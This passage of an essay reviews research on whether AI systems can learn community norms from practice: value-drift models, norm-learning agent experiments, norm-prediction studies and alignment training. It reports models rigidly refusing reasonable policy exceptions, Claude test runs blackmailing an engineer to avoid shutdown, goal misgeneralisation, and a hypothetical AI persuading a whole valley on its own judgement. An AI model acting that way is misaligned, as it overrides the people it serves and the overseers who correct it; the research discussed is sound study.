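New practice is useful evidence of what a community thinks only if the community produced it. Once AI systems are widespread, some of the conduct they learn from will be their own or that of people they have influenced. The Knight First Amendment Institute agenda proposes that AI agents join in punishing violations, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that ignores court orders. This is reasonable because people would have less incentive to comply if half their trading partners overlooked violations. But AI agents would then learn partly from sanctions that other AI agents had imposed.

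Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model one form of this feedback. Each person has an assistant that learns the person's values from their past behaviour, and the person gradually drifts towards the assistant's picture of them. Let V be the person's values, M the assistant's model of those values, and E the values that best suit current conditions. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant,

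dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how quickly people learn from their surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model. If conditions change at a constant speed v, the person settles at a fixed distance behind them:

lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

So the lag grows with the assistant's influence and shrinks as the assistant learns faster. The paper calls α "alignment strength", though it acknowledges that this is not the usual meaning of alignment. The distance between the person and the assistant settles at v/λ regardless of α, so a person who checks whether the assistant still understands them will get the same reassuring answer no matter how far both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

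In an extended version, the conditions themselves respond to people's values, as when institutions follow public opinion. With κ for how strongly they respond, the speed of change falls from v to

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)].

People adapt more slowly, so institutions also change more slowly, which the paper calls "double stagnation". The table uses the paper's default values for λ (0.1) and w (0.05), and sets κ equal to w for illustration.

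| Assistant's influence (α) | How far the person lags behind conditions | Speed of change when institutions follow opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 50% of v |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 33% of v |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 14% of v |

In the paper's simulations of a thousand people and their assistants, populations also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions when the assistants had more influence.

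These results follow more directly from the assumptions than they may appear to. In the basic model, the assistant can only pull people towards their own past, so it could hardly do anything but slow them down. Nobody has measured α or κ for real assistants, and the model concerns people's values in general, not any particular norm. It is useful for showing how large the drag could become and that a user may not notice it.

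As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should weaken its influence whenever the person's values are far from E, the values that suit the new conditions. To do that, the assistant has to know E, and it can't learn E from past practice, because that practice is out of date. It therefore needs a separate source of values. Either somebody tells it E, or it judges for itself which values the new situation calls for. Having the assistant learn faster avoids this problem and removes much of the lag, although they warn that rapid updates may cause instability.

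Feedback could also push a community towards whatever machines happen to do. If assistants start holding places in ten lines at once and nobody stops them in the first month, a learner in the second month will find millions of uncontested examples. On Leibo and colleagues' account, people reproduce a convention because of the weight of precedent, and machines could supply precedents much faster than people can. Designers could reduce this risk by recording which conduct and verdicts came from people and giving little weight to the rest, but this would not undo the influence machines had already had on those people.

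### Whether a list of values would do better

Defenders of norm-following AI can reply that the same objection applies to a system whose designers give it a list of values. A list that included honesty, respect for people's autonomy and concern for their welfare would not settle whether making 37 true claims in 14 minutes respects a voter's autonomy. People learned to use the word "autonomy" from cases involving people with human limits, so its application to superhuman persuasion is as unsettled as that of any norm. A more detailed principle would help only until a case arose that its writers had not foreseen.

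Critics might point out that a system can rank even options that no human ever had if its designers give it a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome. But the designers did not foresee all of these outcomes, so the ranking may be one that nobody would accept on reflection. Incomplete contracts go wrong for the same reason. A norm-following system can at least detect when it has found no precedent.

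Values do have one advantage in new situations. Someone who cares whether people can think for themselves can reason from that concern when she meets a new kind of persuader, even if she has never seen a ruling on one. A system that represents a community's concern for independent thought could reason similarly about what the community would say. It lacks guidance only where the community has not yet formed a concern, or where two of its concerns conflict in a new way. A list of values written by members of that community would probably have the same gaps.

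A system that held the values would then act on its own answer, while a norm-follower would wait or ask. Suppose a dam is about to burst, and a system could persuade everyone in the valley to leave within ten minutes by sending each person the message most likely to sway them. If it waited for a jury, people would die. The practice gives some support for acting, since in an emergency people shout, break down doors and skip the usual courtesies, and their neighbours thank them for it. But a system that acts on its own judgement here would have the same power the next day, when it might be equally convinced that an election is an emergency.

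## What experiments with AI systems show

A system that encounters a new kind of conduct has to rely on what it learned from familiar conduct, and researchers can test what it learned. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran straight past it to the end. In training, reaching the end had always meant getting the coin, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward.

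Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it is a clear case of underdetermination. But the agents had no information about coins or why anyone might want one. Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about what people want, which might help them choose sensibly between goals that fit the same examples.

Jin and colleagues (2022) created MoralExceptQA to test whether language models could predict when people would accept exceptions to rules, such as the rule against cutting in line. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports that models of that period did little better than chance, and often predicted that people would always accept exceptions or never would. Later models do far better on related questions, so the early results are weak evidence about current systems.

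### Learning invented norms

It is hard to test whether a language model can learn a norm from practice, because its training data probably already included discussion of the norm. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, avoided this problem by inventing 48 norms for a community of AI agents. They adapted 38 from a test of how well models follow instructions, including norms that require a check mark in every message or fewer than thirty words. The other ten use made-up words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". A model has seen many check marks, but it could not have learned from its training that this community requires them.

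In the experiment, three agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them know the norm and always follow it. The third, the newcomer, is a small model that answers more accurately when it can read the others' reasoning. If its message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response," without explaining what was wrong. Over fifty questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more and more.

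Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten discussions. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model. Its accuracy stayed below 30% and never approached that of a newcomer whom the others helped unconditionally. So a record of the practice was not enough, although the newcomer had a good reason to use it.

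They then added a "normative module", which edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit gives a model some past discussions and asks it to make the new message consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first writes a short description of the norm and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages from agents who follow the norm with newcomer messages that the community refused.
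- Theory of Mind keeps an estimate of what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

The modules helped, but very unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average, although it produces no statement of the norm. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63% of the time with Google's Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Some norms were also much harder than others.

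| What the norm required | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Inserting a made-up word, or putting something at the start or end | About 45% |
| Meeting a minimum count | 42% |
| Controlling the whole message | 32% |
| Replacing a word with a made-up one | 30% |
| Meeting an exact count | 17% |

The newcomer followed the check-mark norm 79% of the time, but followed the norm of using the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 55% and 5%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large either way.) Some of these failures are counting errors, and a newcomer can know a norm without managing to follow it.

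Other failures are harder to explain that way. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of beginning with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the equivalent norm with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. A learner that understood the first norm should have followed the second at least as often.

The researchers' instructions may account for part of the unevenness. For the Contrastive module's edits, they asked for plain text "with no special characters", yet about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. In the Theory of Mind prompts, they told the model to ignore differences in length, an instruction that Wynn and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong for norms about length.

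The researchers also helped the modules through these prompts by telling the model that a hidden norm might exist and, in some prompts, that it probably involved a word, a symbol or a point of formatting. The model therefore had a strong prior, not drawn from the practice, about what kind of norm to expect. This prior contains no view about what is good, so defenders can cite it as an example of outside help that isn't a value. But it is an easy example, because a rule about check marks gives a learner nothing to value.

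### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Hadfield's definition of normative competence requires a learner to attribute a sanction to the right conduct. To test this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the community habits that had nothing to do with the norm. For instance, the norm might require a smiley face while one agent wrote everything in lower case. The others would respond to a newcomer in the same way whether or not it copied the lower case.

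The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm. Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits, and many combinations copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The two modules designed to attend to sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, still copied the habits, but somewhat less.

Clumsy editing was not the only cause, because the modules sometimes misdescribed the norm itself. In one discussion, the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol, while stars and the words "side" and "velmish" were only habits, but the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must include all four. In another, the norm required a star, but the Contrastive module described a rule about "velmish". More accurate descriptions of the norm did not generally come with less copying.

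Underdetermination does not seem to explain the modules' errors. If one established agent uses "velmish" and another never does, yet the two go on helping each other, the word cannot be compulsory. A newcomer that leaves out the star and still gets an answer has learned that the star is optional. As in the library's reading room, the best evidence was the absence of refusals, and the modules used it poorly. The researchers made this evidence a little harder to use by pooling the responses without labelling who had written each one. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the community would still have refused a message if one feature had been different.

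In a further experiment, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Copying these habits would leave the newcomer fewer words for the rest of its response. The researchers told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that could tell the norm from the habits should have dropped the habits and kept the norm, but accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest model, both fell by more than half under every module.

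Preschool children also copy pointless actions, often because they take the actions to be norms, but Wynn and colleagues cite research in which children copied less when copying had a downside. The comparison is suggestive, though the children were not also answering exam questions, as the models were. Some of the habits that had a downside for the models, such as numbering one's reasoning, also look like good ways to answer a hard question, so a model might have adopted them for that reason.

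In Leibo and colleagues' terms, these newcomers learned conventions, which people reproduce because of precedent, but did not learn which ones are enforced by sanctions. Leibo and colleagues had expected the failures of systems based on language models to look more like forgetting their assigned role. Instead, the newcomers treated everything the other players did as part of their role.

None of the 48 norms has a purpose, so the study cannot show whether a model could find one. It tests a precondition, which is whether a model can tell what a community enforces. A learner that thinks a library enforces both silence and the librarian's taste for green cardigans will look for a purpose that explains both, and will probably get it wrong. The results therefore count against the last step of the defenders' argument, that a machine could learn from examples and corrections what people learn from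 them, at least for the models and modules in the study.

Real norms might be easier to learn, however, because a learner may be able to guess their purpose. A newcomer who guesses that a library's norms are meant to keep it quiet has a reason to disregard the cardigans people wear there. Wynn and colleagues deliberately removed that kind of help by using norms as arbitrary as the rules about wigs and taboo berries. Their experiment is a useful measure of how well a learner can detect enforcement without such help, but a machine in an ordinary workplace would seldom have so little information.

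### Norms that models have read about

Models do much better with norms that people write about. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate various acts were in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The ratings covered 555 combinations of act and place, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating for each combination, and its predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Three later models beat between 96% and 99% of participants.

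The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to predict an average while each participant gave a personal rating. But their predictions were still good, accounting for 89% of the variation in the averages. The large errors were odd. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 for reading in church, but people gave it 6.4, perhaps because they had prayer books in mind.

Strimling and colleagues conclude that a system can learn norms from text alone, without taking part in social life. This finding supports the reply on reading (a), since no designer listed the norms or the values behind them. It doesn't show that conduct alone was enough, because a model may have learned that laughing at an interview is disrespectful by reading thousands of writers who said so. The study also tested only verdicts, which a model could match without representing any purpose.

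A larger comparison suggests that explicit discussion matters. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models underestimated differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

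The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, a model learns the norms that a community's members or visitors have put into words better than those that people simply follow. The researchers note that the prompts may instead have failed to bring out everything the models had learned.

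When the researchers named no society, the models' ratings came closest, or in one case second closest, to the models' own estimates for the United States. This is a problem for the reply, which concerns a particular community's practice. A machine in Algiers that fills gaps with a general picture of how people behave is using something from outside Algerian practice, much as critics say it must, although it is using expectations rather than values it holds.

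Matching people's verdicts doesn't guarantee that a model can predict how they will respond to a breach, either. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that most of the closed-source models it tested rated breaches about as people did, but that closed-source models overestimated contempt from strangers and distant acquaintances by up to 18%. According to the study, models will also underestimate how often communities try to repair the harm. A model with those expectations might take a gentle response as a sign that a breach hardly mattered, when the community simply prefers to repair the harm.

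### Whether models follow the wording or the purpose

Suppose a household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Someone who enters in brand-new shoes breaks only the rule's wording, while someone who enters barefoot with filthy feet defeats only its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) used cases like these to compare language models with people in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. They wrote new versions of the cases that could not have been in the models' training data, and 115 people judged either the old or the new versions.

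Both wording and purpose affected every model's verdicts. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected. All four models in the first experiment did the same, which is good evidence that they had not just memorised published answers. In a second experiment, the verdicts of four newer models typically had a correlation of about 0.91 with people's average verdicts, even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the rating scale.

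So models can use a purpose once they have one. But each story stated the purpose, just as an adult told Bregant's children why they could borrow only four books. The results therefore support the reply's claim that a purpose can guide a machine in new cases, but they are not evidence for or against the claim that a machine can learn the purpose from a community's practice.

When a rule's purpose is left open, models must choose a reading themselves. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined cases in which a narrow and a broad reading of the same rule gave opposite verdicts on whether an AI system had complied. Most of the models acting as judges tended towards the broad reading by default. But most preferred a narrower reading of a rule against offending any non-Western cultural tradition, while broad readings prevailed entirely for a rule about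 minimising existential risks to humanity.

This supports the underdetermination objection more directly than most of the evidence does, because the rule's wording allowed both verdicts and something in the models' training favoured one of them. The support is still limited, because the judges had only the rule's wording and not the record of rulings, excuses and reasons that the defenders rely on.

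### Granting exceptions

A model that can recognise a rule's purpose may not act on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave 303 people and a range of language models six situations in which following a policy to the letter might be unreasonable. In one, a friend has asked you to buy flour for a birthday cake but to spend no more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Most people (92%) would buy it. In another, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Most people (73%) would accept the return. The models nearly always refused to make such exceptions.

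People also became stricter as the breach grew. For example, 91% refused to approve a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted area, but most approved one 0.01 miles outside. The models tended to refuse both. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of situation and severity. Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48.

These results don't contradict those of Nunes and colleagues, because one study was about whether something breaks a rule (the new shoes) and the other was about what to do (whether to buy the flour). Companies also train models to follow instructions closely, and it may be sensible for a machine to ask before departing from a policy. But a shop assistant that turned away every customer whose shirt had arrived torn would be following the policy in a way that hardly any customer, and probably no shop owner, had in mind.

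DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to make the models more flexible by telling them to reason as consequentialists or as virtue ethicists, but this made little difference. When asked to weigh consequences, GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. The model's inflexibility evidently did not come from lacking a general theory of what is good, or at least a prompt could not supply one.

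Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked much better. With just fifty examples of people's decisions and explanations, OpenAI's models came closer to human decisions, including in situations unrelated to the one in the examples. In some cases the yes-or-no decisions alone were enough, but the explanations generally mattered.

This is some of the best evidence for the reply, because people's explanations are part of their practice and the models extended those explanations to new situations. It also confirms, as the duck case suggested, that a learner given verdicts without reasons can get the wrong idea of why they were given. But an explanation such as "if it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't pay" would teach little to a learner with no idea of fault.

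### Teaching conduct and teaching reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar difference in its training. Its tests put Claude in a fictional situation where it could pursue a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with equal numbers of examples.

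They then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on these worked as well as training on a set of temptation examples 28 times as large, and it produced better behaviour on a broader assessment. The effect depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and explains many of its reasons. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

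Like the CoinRun levels, the examples of bare refusal fit more than one lesson. They fit "do not take this kind of bait" just as well as "do not wrong people to reach a goal", and a model that learned only the first could still pass similar tests. Training on conduct in situations like the test improved the test results without reducing misconduct on other measures. This supports the underdetermination objection and also suggests that reasons can remove much of the ambiguity.

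But it does not show that a community's practice supplies those reasons. Claude wrote the explanations following the researchers' instructions, and Anthropic's constitution guided the answers to the dilemmas. This is close to what reading (a) rules out, since a designer had written down the values. The evidence also comes from a company testing its own models. Still, if a system learns more from reasons than from conduct, the defenders can conclude that a system learning from a community should collect the reasons its members give, and ask for reasons when they give none.

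In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argued from example scenarios that designers may need to make the spirit of a norm explicit. They considered methods that learn only from data, such as reinforcement learning, inadequate for robots that deal with people in real time, and proposed combining such learning with common-sense reasoning. The later experiments support their doubts about learning from examples alone. They support the proposed remedy less clearly, since a language model can acquire much common sense from data. It also matters who makes the spirit explicit. If library staff explain that the ban on calls protects readers, their explanation is part of the community's practice, but if an engineer guesses the purpose and writes it into the system, the engineer adds a value judgement from outside that practice.

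None of these experiments tested whether a model could work out the purpose of an unfamiliar norm. A modified version of *Reading the Room* could do this. Suppose two communities of agents refuse any message of fifty words or more, one because its communication channel is slow and the other because the people who read the messages are busy. Their practice would look the same until both communities got a faster channel. Long messages would then become acceptable in the first community but remain unwelcome in the second. Researchers could show the newcomer only refusals at first, then add exemptions, excuses and stated reasons one at a time, to see which evidence lets it predict how each community will respond to the faster channel.
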